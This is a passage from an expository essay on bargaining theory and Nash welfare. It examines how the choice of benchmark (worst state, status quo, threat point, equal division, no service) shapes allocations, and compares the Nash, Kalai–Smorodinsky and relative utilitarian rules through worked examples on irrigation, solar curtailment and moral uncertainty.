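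- the set of feasible utilities is convex and closed, and has an upper limit on some weighted sum of utilities with positive weights;
- if a list of utilities is feasible, so is any list that gives people less;
- at least one feasible outcome is better than the benchmark for everyone.

Under these conditions, all three rules pass the basic test that the person whose benchmark rises must not lose. Thomson also considered a stronger requirement, which adds that nobody else may gain. With two people, this addition makes no difference, given the usual properties of such rules. With three or more, the egalitarian rule meets the stronger requirement but the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules do not. Thomson's later survey, *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining* (2022), splits the stronger requirement into two axioms, one about the person whose benchmark moves and one about everyone else.

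With a third farmer on the irrigation channel, raising one person's benchmark under Nash welfare can also benefit someone else. Nadia grows vegetables too, and her utilities are the same as Mira's. If the cooperative adopts plan A with probability p, the product of the three gains is (5 + 5p)(5 + 5p)(10 − 7p), which is largest at p = 13/21, about 62 per cent. Suppose Mira digs a well that she would use only if the channel ran dry, so that having no water from the channel is worth 3 to her instead of 0. Her gain becomes 2 + 5p, and the best probability rises to 74 per cent. Mira's expected utility rises from 8.1 to 8.7, and so does Nadia's, although Nadia has no well. Tomas's falls from 5.7 to 4.8. *On the Sensitivity Matrix of the Nash Bargaining Solution* (2005) shows that under Nash's rule, whenever one person's benchmark rises, at least one other person ends up worse off.

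The example also contains what bargaining theorists call a transfer paradox. Suppose that while Mira digs her well, Nadia learns that a dry channel would leave salt in her soil, so that getting no water is worth −1 to her. This worsens Nadia's fallback, while the well improves Mira's. The best probability of plan A is then 72 per cent. Nadia's expected utility is 8.6, which is higher than the 8.1 she had before her position weakened, because Mira wants the same plan.

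Bossert (1994), in *Disagreement point monotonicity, transfer responsiveness, and the egalitarian bargaining solution*, looks for a rule without such side effects. When one person's benchmark rises and another's falls, Bossert's condition requires that the first not lose, the second not gain, and nobody else gain more than the first or lose more than the second. For three or more people, only the egalitarian rule meets this condition together with continuity, weak Pareto and the requirement that nobody end up below their benchmark. Both the condition and the rule compare the sizes of different people's gains. Bossert acknowledges this and defends it on the grounds that arbitrators make such comparisons all the time. Under cardinal non-comparability, a planner can neither state the condition nor apply the rule.

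### A rich person, a poor person and $100

When people divide money, a person's benchmark matters more if utility is curved. Guillermo Owen's textbook *Game Theory* has a well-known example in which two people will receive $100 if they can agree how to divide it. One is very rich, and the other has only $100. Because $100 hardly changes the rich person's circumstances, Owen treats that person's utility as linear over this range. The poor person's utility is the logarithm of total wealth.

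Measure gains from the status quo, in which the rich person keeps the existing fortune and the poor person keeps $100. If the rich person receives x dollars, the poor person ends up with 200 − x, and the product of the gains is

x × (log(200 − x) − log 100).

At the maximum, the slope of this expression is zero:

log((200 − x) / 100) = x / (200 − x).

At x = 50, the left side is 0.405 and the right side is 0.333, so x should be higher. At x = 60, the left side is 0.336 and the right side is 0.429, so x should be lower. Owen gives the answer as $54.40 for the rich person and $45.60 for the poor one, though a more exact figure for the rich person is $54.53.

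The poor person gets less than half because the first few dollars are worth the most to someone with $100, so $45 already gives them about 54 per cent of the gain they would get from having all the money. The rich person needs $54 to get that far. Nash welfare weighs a further dollar by how much it adds relative to the gain someone already has, and by that standard it now does more for the rich person. This split is believable as a forecast of what two hard bargainers would agree, since the rich person can more easily walk away, but it is hard to accept as a judgement about who should have the money. Kaneko and Nakamura wanted a measure of welfare, not a theory of bargaining, and refused to use the status quo as their origin.

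Suppose instead that the benchmark is a state in which neither person owns anything. Owen's logarithm has no finite value at zero wealth, so let the poor person's utility be log(1 + wealth), which changes the previous answer by about three cents. Suppose also that the rich person has a million dollars and utility that is linear in wealth down to zero. Receiving the whole $100 would raise the rich person's gain over the benchmark by 0.01 per cent, but would raise the poor person's by 15 per cent, from 4.62 to 5.30. The product of the two gains is largest when the poor person gets everything.

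Under these utilities the poor person gets the full $100 as long as the other has more than about $1,066, so the result doesn't depend on an enormous fortune. A straight line is also the assumption most favourable to the rich person, because if their utility flattened as wealth grew, the next dollar would add an even smaller proportion to their gain over owning nothing.

Both calculations use the same formula, the same $100 and nearly the same utilities. When the benchmark is the status quo, the rich person's fortune is not counted as a gain, because the rich person has it whether or not the two agree. When the benchmark is zero holdings, the fortune counts as a gain the rich person has already made.

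### A benchmark far below everything

In the zero-holdings case, the rich person's gain hardly varies between the options, because nearly all of it is the fortune. Something similar happens to everyone if the benchmark is a catastrophe and the options are ordinary ones. Measure each person's utility from some everyday state, and let the benchmark lie a distance Dᵢ below that state for person i. The gain is then Dᵢ + uᵢ, and the logarithm of Nash welfare is the sum over all people of

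log Dᵢ + log(1 + uᵢ/Dᵢ).

The first term is the same for every option, so it doesn't affect the ranking. When uᵢ is small compared with Dᵢ, the second term is almost exactly uᵢ/Dᵢ. As the benchmark moves farther away, the ranking therefore approaches a ranking by the sum of uᵢ/Dᵢ, which is a weighted utilitarian sum where person i has weight 1/Dᵢ.

*On the relation between the Nash bargaining solution and the weighting method* (Szidarovszky and Forgó, 2003) proves this for the best outcome in any convex bargaining problem. The paper places the benchmark at −αr, where r lists a positive number for each person, and lets α grow without bound. The Nash outcome then converges to one that maximises the weighted sum of utilities with weights 1/rᵢ. Several outcomes may tie on that sum, but the limit is still a single point, the unique minimum of a convex optimisation problem. The next term in the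 logarithm's expansion, −½(uᵢ/Dᵢ)², suggests why: among outcomes with the same weighted sum, its total across people is largest where the rescaled utilities are most even. Forgó had defined this limit as a bargaining solution in 1983, and *On the implementation of the L-Nash bargaining solution in two-person bargaining games* (Forgó and Fülöp, 2008) looks for a game whose players would reach it by pursuing their own interests.

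Moving the benchmark can reverse the ranking of options A and B. With the benchmark at (−1000, −1000), A has the larger product, 1010 × 1004 = 1,014,040 against 1006 × 1006 = 1,012,036 for B. With the benchmark at (−1000, −400), B has the larger product, 408,436 against 408,040. One unit of the second person's utility counts for one unit of the first person's in the first case and 2.5 in the second. The planner still hasn't compared anyone's units, since changing the second person's unit would also rescale D₂. But the choice of benchmark sets an exchange rate between the two people, and the less terrible the benchmark is for someone, the more that person's ordinary utility counts. Two benchmarks that sound equally dreadful, such as a famine and a war, could easily give different rates.

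With a fixed exchange rate, Nash welfare also loses its distinctive ability to rank a lottery above both plans. When the benchmark was no water, the best choice for Mira and Tomas was a lottery, because the implicit weights shifted with their gains. If the benchmark is instead a catastrophe worth −1000 to each of them, on the same scales, the weights are nearly equal and barely change. Moving from plan B to plan A gives Mira 5 more and Tomas 7 less, so the best choice is plan B for certain. If the catastrophe is worth −2000 to Tomas and still −1000 to Mira, his weight halves and the best choice is plan A for certain.

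### People who cannot gain

If the benchmark instead moves up towards the options, it eventually reaches the best that somebody can get. This happens if the channel also serves Ivo, a farmer who has a spring and is equally well off under plan A, plan B and no water. Ivo's gain is always zero, so every product is zero, and Nash welfare ranks closing the channel as high as the plans that Mira and Tomas both prefer to it.

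The planner can leave Ivo out, because he doesn't care which option wins. The problem is harder when any of several people could gain but not all of them at once. In an example from *Maximum Nash Welfare and Other Stories About EFX* (2020), two of the three people want the same item and nothing else. One of them must go without it, so every allocation scores zero, and maximising the score can't separate good allocations from bad ones. Researchers who study the division of indivisible goods usually handle such cases by first making the number of people with a positive value as large as possible, then maximising the product of those people's values. *Fairness under Equal-Sized Bundles* (2025) uses the same two steps. *Extending the Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare* (2023) remarks that without such a rule, the method loses one of its main guarantees, that no one envies another person's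 bundle once a single item is removed from it.

The two-step rule has a drawback for a planner who wants to avoid comparing people. Call the two rivals in the example Ana and Ben, and suppose the third person gets the same thing either way. If Ana gets the item, the product is Ana's value times the third person's. If Ben gets it, the product is Ben's value times the third person's. A planner who picks the larger product is comparing Ana's value with Ben's, and doubling Ana's unit can change the winner. Choosing by the product avoids this problem only when the same people appear in it under every option. To avoid the comparison here, the planner would have to treat the two allocations as tied or choose between Ana and Ben on other grounds.

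Another repair adds an amount to each person's utility before multiplying, which lowers the benchmark by the same amount. In *Approximations for Allocating Indivisible Items with Concave-Additive Valuations* (2021), the amount is a fraction ω, between 0 and 1, of the value each person puts on their favourite item. Because this amount is in the person's own units, changing those units doesn't affect the ranking. Giving the item to Ana now ties exactly with giving it to Ben, and tossing a coin for it ranks above both.

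The choice of ω can decide the ranking. Suppose one allocation gives Ana the whole value of her favourite item and Ben nothing, and another gives each of them 30 per cent of the value of their favourite. With ω = 0.1 the scores are 1.1 × 0.1 = 0.11 and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the even allocation wins. With ω = 0.5 they are 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the first allocation wins. The ranking reverses at ω = 0.225. I know of nothing in either person's preferences that a planner could use to choose between values of ω above and below that point.

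If the benchmark rises further, some options leave a person below it, and Kaneko and Nakamura's theorem doesn't cover these. With A = (10, 4) and B = (6, 6) as before, the second person loses under A from the benchmark (0, 5), so B is the only option left to rank. From (7, 5), A leaves the second person below the benchmark and B leaves the first below it, so Nash welfare can't rank either option. It can still rank some lotteries between them. If the chance of A is between 25 and 50 per cent, both people's expected utilities are above the benchmark, and Nash welfare is highest at 37.5 per cent. Whichever option the lottery produces, one person ends up below the benchmark.

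A high benchmark gives a veto to anyone a change would make worse off. The planner can remove the veto by lowering the benchmark until no option leaves anyone below it, but the further it drops, the closer the ranking comes to a weighted sum. How far it drops for each person then determines the weight on that person's utility.

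## The candidates for a benchmark

With two people, the benchmark is the outcome each would have to risk to get the option they prefer. Mira would accept up to a 50 per cent risk of no water to get plan A instead of plan B. Tomas would accept up to a 70 per cent risk of no water to get B instead of A. Nash welfare ranks plan B higher because Tomas would accept the greater risk. The same test works for any two people and any benchmark worse than both options. Frederik Zeuthen, a Danish economist, analysed wage bargaining in similar terms in 1930. The choice of benchmark matters because people who would readily risk having no water may refuse any risk of famine.

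The benchmark is also a floor, because Nash welfare can't rank an option that leaves anyone below it. Some of the following arguments support a candidate as a floor but give no reason to measure gains from it.

### The worst state for everyone

Kaneko and Nakamura ask the planner to imagine one of the worst states for everybody and use it as the benchmark. Everything people already have then counts as a gain, as the rich person's fortune did in Owen's example with a benchmark of zero holdings, and this suits a measure of social welfare. A worst state also gives nobody a veto, because no allocation can leave anyone worse off than it does.

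Sometimes such a state is easy to name. Suppose a road authority can afford to rebuild one of two junctions, and the options differ only in who might die in a crash. If the benchmark is that everyone dies, a person's gain is their chance of surviving times whatever survival is worth to them. The second factor is the same whichever junction the authority rebuilds, so it can rank the junctions by the product of the survival chances. If the risks are independent, this product is the chance that nobody dies. For small risks the ranking is almost the same as a ranking by expected deaths, so every life counts equally, although the authority has not compared what survival is worth to different people.

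The result changes if the benchmark is instead that everyone lives in permanent agony. On a scale with death at 0 and an ordinary life at 1, suppose agony is at −1 for Lena and −0.1 for Paul. A small risk r of death then lowers the logarithm of Lena's gain by about r/2 and Paul's by about r/1.1. The authority would now expose Lena to an extra risk of 1.8 in a million to spare Paul a risk of one in a million. Both benchmarks meet Kaneko and Nakamura's condition as long as every available option is better than either.

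The planner would also struggle to get the numbers. With universal death as the benchmark, the cooperative would have to ask Mira what chance of everyone dying she would accept to get plan A instead of plan B. Few people can tell by introspection whether their answer is one in a million or two in a million, but the second answer would give Mira twice as much influence as the first. Someone who refuses any such risk violates the continuity axiom, and then no von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function can represent their preferences over both universal death and the plans.

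### No allocation or no service

A planner who controls a single service can use a milder benchmark, in which that service stops and the rest of life goes on. Hall and colleagues observe that engineers usually have a reference like this at hand, such as a fallback policy, a minimal service or the system's performance when it fails. They also stress that these decisions are narrow, for instance sharing out power among a fixed set of houses today. A benchmark that removes only the service being allocated suits such decisions, and people can picture it well enough to give sensible answers about risk.

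Solar curtailment, where a grid operator has to cut producers' output, is a good test. Suppose two households can generate 10 kilowatts each, but each kilowatt from the second strains the grid twice as much because that household is at the far end of the line. The operator can accept outputs x₁ and x₂ only if x₁ + 2x₂ is at most 12. Cutting as little as possible in total leaves the households with 10 and 1 kilowatts. Cutting both by the same amount leaves them with 4 each. If the benchmark is full curtailment, where neither household supplies any power, Nash welfare is x₁ × x₂, which is largest at 6 and 3.

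Engineers call the last allocation proportionally fair, a term they also use for sharing capacity on the internet. It means that no feasible change produces total percentage gains larger than the total percentage losses. Moving from 6 and 3 to 10 and 1, for instance, would raise the first household's output by 67 per cent and lower the second's by 67 per cent. Hall and colleagues point out that a proportionally fair rule never shuts any household off entirely, which answers the worry that uneven curtailment discourages people from investing in panels.

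Full curtailment is a strange fallback for a household with solar panels, though, because it could run its own appliances on their output without using the grid. Matt, Shilov and Bolognani (2026), in *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment*, compare a fallback of zero generation with one in which every household generates enough for its own demand. Suppose two households can again produce 10 kilowatts each, the first is using 8 and the second 2, and the grid can take 5 from them combined. With the zero-generation fallback, maximizing Nash welfare has each household generate 7.5. The first then has to buy half a kilowatt while some of its own capacity goes unused, and the second exports 5.5. With the own-demand fallback, maximizing Nash welfare has them generate 10 and 5, so they export 2 and 3.

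Matt and colleagues use the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives 7.5 each when the reference point is zero generation, and 9 and 6 when it is own demand. They show that several curtailment rules from the engineering literature are this same rule with different reference points, so part of a long technical dispute about fair curtailment is a dispute about benchmarks. They don't claim that engineering can resolve it. In their account, the fallback determines how much access a household is entitled to, regardless of what its neighbours request.

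Elokda and colleagues measure gains on their highway against a benchmark in which no one is allocated a priority place. In their example, 9,000 drivers cross in a rush hour of 150 minutes, priority lanes carry a fifth of the traffic, and everyone would like to travel at nine. A driver's discomfort rises by 1 for each quarter-hour too early and by 4 for each quarter-hour too late, and is 8 in the general lanes. A priority place at nine therefore gives a gain of 8, and one a quarter of an hour later gives a gain of 4. At the Nash optimum every driver gains something. If the controller instead adds up urgencies as though they were comparable, drivers whose urgency never varies are never admitted to the priority lanes and gain nothing.

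"No allocation" could mean a road without priority lanes or a road whose priority lanes admit nobody. In this model a driver's discomfort is 8 either way. On a real road, closing a fifth of the capacity would probably lengthen the queues, so the two benchmarks would differ. "No water" is also ambiguous for the farmers. If the channel closes tomorrow, Tomas loses trees that took ten years to grow. If there had never been a channel, he might have planted olives instead. His benchmark is much lower if the channel closes tomorrow, and under Nash welfare a lower benchmark never helps the person who has it.

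Sometimes the service can't stop. If the law requires a heating system to keep every flat above 16 degrees, for example, no state without heating is feasible. Hall and colleagues list the choice of a feasible benchmark under such constraints as an open problem.

### The status quo

The American economist James Buchanan built a theory of politics on the status quo, above all in *The Limits of Liberty* (1975). He argued that reform has to start from where people are now, though he did not think the existing distribution was just. He also denied that any outside judge can say which changes are improvements, so the remaining test is whether everyone affected agrees. People will agree only to what benefits them, so a reform has to make everyone better off than under the status quo. A planner who meets this test can tell anyone who complains that they gained from the reform.

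That is a good argument for the status quo as a floor. It doesn't show that gains over the status quo should guide the choice among options above the floor. In Owen's example, every split of the $100 that gives both people something passes Buchanan's test. The test gives no more support to the split of 54 to 46 that Nash welfare selects than to 20 to 80 in the poor person's favour. To prefer the 54 to 46 split, the planner needs a separate reason for weighing proportional gains from this starting point.

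New York's toll on driving into Manhattan shows both the appeal and the drawback of the status quo as a benchmark. The economist William Vickrey first worked out congestion pricing in 1952, for the city's subway. The toll on cars began in January 2025, at a peak price of $9 instead of the $15 originally proposed. Elokda and colleagues suggest viewing the delay as a long negotiation in which failed talks left everyone with the status quo, and they wonder whether aiming for maximum Nash welfare would have ended the negotiation sooner.

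A toll might leave everyone better off than the status quo, but only with compensation. A driver who pays $9 to save ten minutes worth $4 is $5 worse off on every trip, and while that driver loses, Nash welfare measured from the status quo can't rank the toll. People who prefer an untolled road also keep it while the talks go on. If traffic would have kept growing without a toll, the planner has to decide whether the benchmark is this year's road or the slower road that drivers would face in ten years.

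### The threat point

Nash's 1950 paper took the outcome of failed talks as given. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), Nash derived it from what the parties could do to each other. Each party first commits to a threat, an action it will take if there is no agreement. The outcome if both carried out their threats becomes the benchmark, and the parties then settle on the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains over it. Since both can foresee the settlement, each chooses its threat for the effect on the settlement rather than for what the threat would bring if carried out.

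Suppose Mira's farm is upstream of Tomas's. They earn 30 each if they farm separately and 100 in total if they cooperate. Mira can also block the stream, which would leave her with 20 and Tomas with 5. If utility is linear in money, Mira's share is again half of 100 + d₁ − d₂.

| Benchmark | Mira's fallback | Tomas's fallback | Split of the 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| They farm separately | 30 | 30 | 50 to 50 |
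| Mira carries out her best threat | 20 | 5 | 57.5 to 42.5 |
| What each can secure whatever the other does | 30 | 5 | 62.5 to 37.5 |

Mira would lose 10 by blocking the stream, but threatening to block it gains her an extra 7.5 without her having to do it. Nash had to assume that something binds the parties to their threats, since Tomas could otherwise ignore hers. The last row uses what each farmer can guarantee if the other does their worst. It favors Mira even more, because it counts the harm she could do to Tomas but not what she would lose by doing it.

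The argument for a threat point is that the settlement will last. If Mira can block the stream, she may reopen a settlement that ignores that power, so a planner who wants peace on the river has reason to give her what she could get by threatening to use it. But this rewards people for their power to do harm, which is why John Rawls and Amartya Sen both rejected such splits as a standard of justice.

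Wage negotiations are the standard application, and it is easy to pick the wrong benchmark for them. Suppose a firm and its workers together produce 100 a week. During a strike, the workers receive 20 in strike pay and the firm earns nothing. The workers could also quit and earn 50 elsewhere. Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky showed in 1986 that if the parties settle because they are impatient, the benchmark is what they receive during the dispute, and outside jobs matter only if they pay more than the settlement would. The workers then get 60. An economist who used the outside jobs as the benchmark would predict 75.

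### Gauthier's initial bargaining position

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier looks for a bargain that rational people would both make and keep. Each person's initial bargaining position is what they bring to the bargain, minus anything they gained by making others worse off. Gauthier decides what to subtract using his version of a proviso in John Locke's theory of property. Under this proviso, nobody may better their own position through interaction that worsens someone else's, unless they must do so to avoid becoming worse off themselves. Mira has worsened Tomas's position if he could have expected to do better in her absence.

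Blocking the stream fails this test. Mira would do it only to extract something from Tomas, and without her he could have earned at least 30. The benchmark therefore returns to separate farming, and the split returns to 50 each. Ordinary irrigation passes, even if it leaves less water downstream, because Mira would lose her crop without it. Gauthier's proviso forbids taking advantage of people, which is narrower than forbidding harm.

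Gauthier defended the proviso as a requirement of rationality and illustrated the point with a story about masters and slaves. Keeping slaves at work by force is costly for the masters and miserable for the slaves, so both would be better off if the masters stopped using force and the slaves went on serving voluntarily. With slavery as the starting point, this counts as a mutual gain under both the status quo and threat point benchmarks. But once the force ends, the former slaves have no reason to keep serving. Gauthier concluded that people can rationally comply only with agreements that start from a position free of coercion.

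The story works only if the masters can't bring back the whips. If they can, serving may remain the former slaves' best choice, and rationality alone no longer rules out a bargain that starts from slavery. A planner would then need a moral reason to reject that bargain, and there are many such reasons.

The proviso is also hard to apply outside small examples. Estimating what Tomas would earn in a world without Mira takes some guesswork, and estimating what a surgeon would earn in a world without taxpayers, teachers or patients takes far more. The proviso does not correct for differences in talent and luck, so a person who could produce nothing alone starts with nothing.

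### Equal division and random assignment

A planner who doubts that anyone has a better claim than anyone else can start from equal shares or, if the goods can't be divided, from a uniformly random assignment, in which everyone has the same chance of getting each object. Neither benchmark requires the planner to imagine a catastrophe or know who harmed whom. Equal shares are also attractive because gains over them arise only when people want different things. For example, Mira can give Tomas late water she doesn't need in exchange for early water he doesn't need.

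Aldridge (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Matching*, uses random assignment as the benchmark for matching people, or AI agents that shop for them, to scarce objects. An agent's benchmark is the average value of all the objects to that agent, and its gain is the value of the object it receives minus that average. One small example has three agents and three products, with these values (rounded):

| | Product 1 | Product 2 | Product 3 | Average |
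|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 67 | 54 | 33 | 51 |
| Agent 2 | 59 | 58 | 34 | 50 |
| Agent 3 | 46 | 42 | 25 | 37 |

Whoever gets product 3 falls below the benchmark, so all six possible assignments score zero. Aldridge proves more generally that no deterministic matching gives everyone a gain when agents agree too strongly on which objects are best. A quick test for a matching that gives everyone a gain, based on a single score per product, succeeded in only 22 of 100 simulated markets with ten agents and ten products.

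In the small example, agent 2 cares little whether it gets product 1 or product 2, while agent 1 cares a good deal, so a lottery that swaps some of their chances can leave all three agents above the benchmark. If the agents had identical preferences, no lottery could make them all better off than the benchmark. The same is true when people divide a single good, such as money, and all want more of it. Giving one person more than an equal share leaves someone else with less, so the outcome is the benchmark itself, equal division.

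Equal division also depends on what the planner divides. Equal litres and equal hours at the sluice are different benchmarks if the flow varies during the day. Tomas might also object that equal shares ignore the fact that his grandfather dug the channel. He may be wrong, but to answer him the planner would have to say who has a claim to the water, and the case for equal division starts from the assumption that nobody's claim is better than anyone else's.

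### Defaults for bargaining among moral theories

The same problem can arise when one person is unsure which moral theory is true, because the theories may disagree about what to do without sharing a unit for comparing how much is at stake. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat the theories as bargainers and choose the option with the largest Nash product. The exponent on each theory's gain is the person's credence in that theory, or how likely they think it is to be true.

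Two farmers who fail to agree end up somewhere. Moral theories don't, because their bargaining is a metaphor, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that there is no obvious fact about what would happen without agreement. They describe the task as finding a benchmark that gives a satisfactory theory of choice, and they mention several:

- the anti-utopia point, which gives each theory the lowest value that any available option has for it (or any option on the Pareto frontier, where no theory can do better without another doing worse);
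- the random dictator point, the expected result of a lottery that picks each theory with a probability equal to the person's credence in it and then does what that theory ranks highest;
- a default from outside the problem, such as doing nothing, or doing whatever is best on non-moral grounds.

With two options and two theories that rank them in opposite ways, the anti-utopia and random dictator defaults lead to the same choice. With the anti-utopia default, the Nash product is largest when the person picks each theory's favourite with a probability equal to their credence in that theory. The random dictator default is that same lottery, and the person stays there because neither theory can gain without the other losing.

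The anti-utopia and random dictator points can lead to different choices when a compromise option is available. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an example in which option A is worth 1 to the first theory and 0 to the second, option C is worth 0 and 1, and option B is worth 0.7 to both. With the anti-utopia point as the benchmark, B is the best choice for any credence in the first theory between 30 and 70 per cent. At a credence of 70 per cent, the theories have expected values of 0.7 and 0.3 at the random dictator point, so B is no gain for the first theory. The Nash product is then largest for a lottery with a 40 per cent chance of A and a 60 per cent chance of B.

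Using inaction as the benchmark favours some moral theories before any bargaining starts, even though it looks like the natural default for someone deciding whether to act. Moral theories differ on whether omissions matter, and a theory on which inaction is nearly satisfactory has a stronger bargaining position than one on which failing to help is a grave wrong.

Charitable giving suggests something like the random dictator point. In *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022), representatives of the theories receive the person's resources in proportion to the person's credence in each theory, and bargain from there. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant find it intuitively attractive for an unsure philanthropist to split donations in the same proportions, and note that real philanthropists already do something similar. The split is easy to compute and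 gives every theory a share. But it assumes that a theory's fair share of the money equals its probability of being true, and a theory of choice under moral uncertainty ought to explain whether that is so. If each theory has a favourite charity that it rates far above the rest, no agreement can improve on the split for all of them, so bargaining changes nothing.

The 2019 draft tentatively concluded that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness, a rival method that puts the theories' verdicts on a common scale and averages them. The published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024), leaves the comparison open.

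### Arguments that don't rest on fairness

Some of these arguments don't depend on fairness. A planner who wants to rank every option needs a benchmark below all of them, which is a technical reason to set it low. But this reason doesn't determine which low benchmark to use. Universal death and universal agony were both low enough for the road authority, and Lena's life had a different weight under each.

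The threat point rests on a forecast of where hard bargaining ends, and that forecast can be accurate without being fair. To use the threat point as a measure of welfare, the planner must also assume that Mira's ability to block the stream should count in her favour. That is a claim about what people deserve, and many would reject it once it was stated explicitly.

Gauthier's argument is the most ambitious, since he tries to derive a moral constraint from rationality alone. It succeeds if the masters have given up the power to coerce their slaves, but if they have kept that power, the conclusion requires a moral premise.

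The remaining reason to choose a benchmark is convenience. Household meters record output and demand but not the worst imaginable state, so a grid operator may reasonably prefer a benchmark it can check. Convenience can settle the choice when only one candidate is measurable, but in the solar case zero generation and own demand are both easy to measure. The first household gets 7.5 kilowatts under zero generation and 10 under own demand, so an operator who picks zero generation because the formula is shorter still owes that household a reason for the 2.5-kilowatt difference.

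## Measures that take their reference points from the options

A planner who can't defend any of these benchmarks may try to do without one. Several rules rate each option for each person by where it falls between the worst and the best that person could get from the decision. Each person's scale then comes from their own preferences over the options, so nobody has to imagine a famine or decide whether last year's timetable was fair.

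### Worst option 0, best option 1

Relative utilitarianism scores each person's worst option 0 and their best option 1, places the other options in between according to the person's choices among lotteries, and adds up everyone's scores for each option. If the cooperative's options are no water, plan A and plan B, Mira's scores are 0, 1 and 0.5, and Tomas's are 0, 0.3 and 1. Plan B wins by 1.5 to 1.3. Doubling all of Mira's numbers no longer matters, because the rule weights them by 1 divided by her range, the distance between her worst and best options.

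Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derive the rule from weakened versions of Arrow's axioms. They mainly weaken independence, so that the social ranking can respond to how strongly people prefer one option to another. A benchmark measure gauges that strength against one fixed state, while relative utilitarianism uses two options for each person, which may differ from person to person.

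Computer scientists who study voting and allocation often scale utilities in a similar way. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (Aziz 2019) collects their reasons. Scaling gives people an equal say and stops anyone from dominating the total by reporting very large numbers. It also supports a guarantee that holds whatever units people use. If an allocation reaches 80 per cent of the highest possible scaled total, no other allocation can give everyone at least 1.25 times as much utility and someone more than that. The guarantee still needs a zero point for each person, because ratios of utility are meaningless without one.

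With only two options, an equal say means one vote each, so the rule becomes a majority vote. If the cooperative removes the "no water" option, Mira scores 1 for A and 0 for B, Tomas scores the reverse, and the plans tie, regardless of the lottery data.

The earlier example from Hall and colleagues, with costs of (2, 4) under x and (4, 2) under y, uses the same scaling. While z costs (3, 3), each person's range is 2 and x and y tie at 3. When z changes to (1, 8), the ranges become 3 and 6, and the totals become

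x: 2/3 + 4/6 = 4/3

y: 4/3 + 2/6 = 5/3

and x wins, because these are costs. The first person still saves 2 under x and the second still saves 2 under y. But the second person now has a much worse outcome to fear from z, so a saving of 2 covers only a third of that person's range, while it covers two thirds of the first person's. The second person loses influence over the choice between x and y by having more to lose from z.

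### Equal shares of the best possible gain

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives everyone the same fraction of their largest possible gain. It takes the top of each person's scale from the options, but the bottom is still a benchmark. If plan A has probability p, Mira's fraction is (5 + 5p)/10 and Tomas's is (10 − 7p)/10, which are equal at p = 5/12.

| Rule, with no water at zero | Chance of plan A | Mira's share of her best gain | Tomas's share of his |
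|---|---|---|---|
| Nash welfare | 21% | 61% | 85% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 42% | 71% | 71% |
| Relative utilitarianism | 0% | 50% | 100% |

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule as a replacement for Nash's. They objected that Nash's rule can leave someone worse off when that person's prospects improve. Suppose two people can reach gains of (0, 1), (1, 0) or (0.75, 0.75), or any lottery among these. Both rules give each person 0.75. If (1, 0.7) then replaces (0.75, 0.75), the second person can get at least as much as before, whatever the first gets. Yet Nash's rule now chooses (1, 0.7), which reduces the second person's gain to 0.7, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each person 0.77. For two people, it is the only rule that avoids such losses while also satisfying Pareto, treating the two alike and ignoring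 changes of scale.

Anyone using the rule must still choose a benchmark. *The Kalai-Smorodinski solution for many-objective Bayesian optimization* (2019), which uses the rule to balance competing objectives, says that the outcome depends strongly on the disagreement point. Mira's well makes a dry channel worth 3 to her instead of 0, which raises the chance of plan A from 42 to 51 per cent. The split in the solar example also depended on whether the fallback was zero generation or own demand.

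The rule can also give bad results in larger groups. Suppose two farmers compete for the same water, and Petra's mill runs at full speed whichever of them gets it. The possible gains are (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and, with no water, (0, 0, 0). Under any lottery, Petra's gain equals the sum of the farmers' gains, so all three can be equal only at zero, and the rule would leave the water unused. Roth (1979), in *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games*, proved that with three or more people no Pareto-optimal rule keeps the other properties that single out the two-person solution. Garcia-Segarra and Gines-Vilar (2015), in *The impossibility of Paretian monotonic solutions*, show that the conflict remains even if the rule need not treat people alike. The usual fix is to raise the lowest fraction as far as possible and then raise the fraction of anyone else who can still gain.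 This gives the farmers a half each and Petra her full gain, but by Roth's theorem it must give up some of the original properties.

*Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) objects that, under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, someone who can gain very little may hold down everyone else's gains. The objection doesn't depend on comparing gains between people. Suppose 99 villagers want a bridge and one wants a ferry, and neither side gains anything from the other's choice. If the bridge is built with probability p, each of the 99 gets a fraction p of their maximum gain, and the last villager gets 1 − p. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule equalises these fractions, so it gives each project a 50 per cent chance. Nash welfare gives the bridge a 99 per cent chance, and relative utilitarianism builds it for certain. A rule that ignores how many people are on each side may suit bargaining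 between two parties, but it is a poor measure of a village's welfare.

*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) shows that the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, like Nash welfare, conflicts with the expected utility axioms. Relative utilitarianism satisfies them because it is a sum.

### Leaving out the options that nobody should choose

In relative utilitarianism, adding an option that no one would choose can change the ranking of the others. Suppose a surveyor proposes plan D, which would run the channel through Tomas's orchard. Tomas rates it −40 and Mira rates it 2, so both prefer plans A and B to it. Tomas's range grows from 10 to 50, and plan A now beats plan B by 1.86 to 1.5. In 1951, Arrow criticised scaling from 0 to 1 for this sensitivity and called the result "extremely unsatisfactory".

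Gonczarowski and Segev (2026), in *Quantifying Inefficiency*, remove this defect by setting the scale with undominated options only. An option is dominated if some other option or lottery is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Each person's worst undominated option scores 0 and their best scores 1. The inefficiency of an option is the highest available average score minus that option's average score. This is an average loss per person, measured on a scale set by the range of outcomes over which people conflict.

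Gonczarowski and Segev prove that this is the only measure, up to one constant for all problems, that meets six conditions:

- An option that is worse for someone and better for nobody has a higher inefficiency.
- Swapping people's preferences changes nothing.
- The inefficiency of a lottery is the average inefficiency of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
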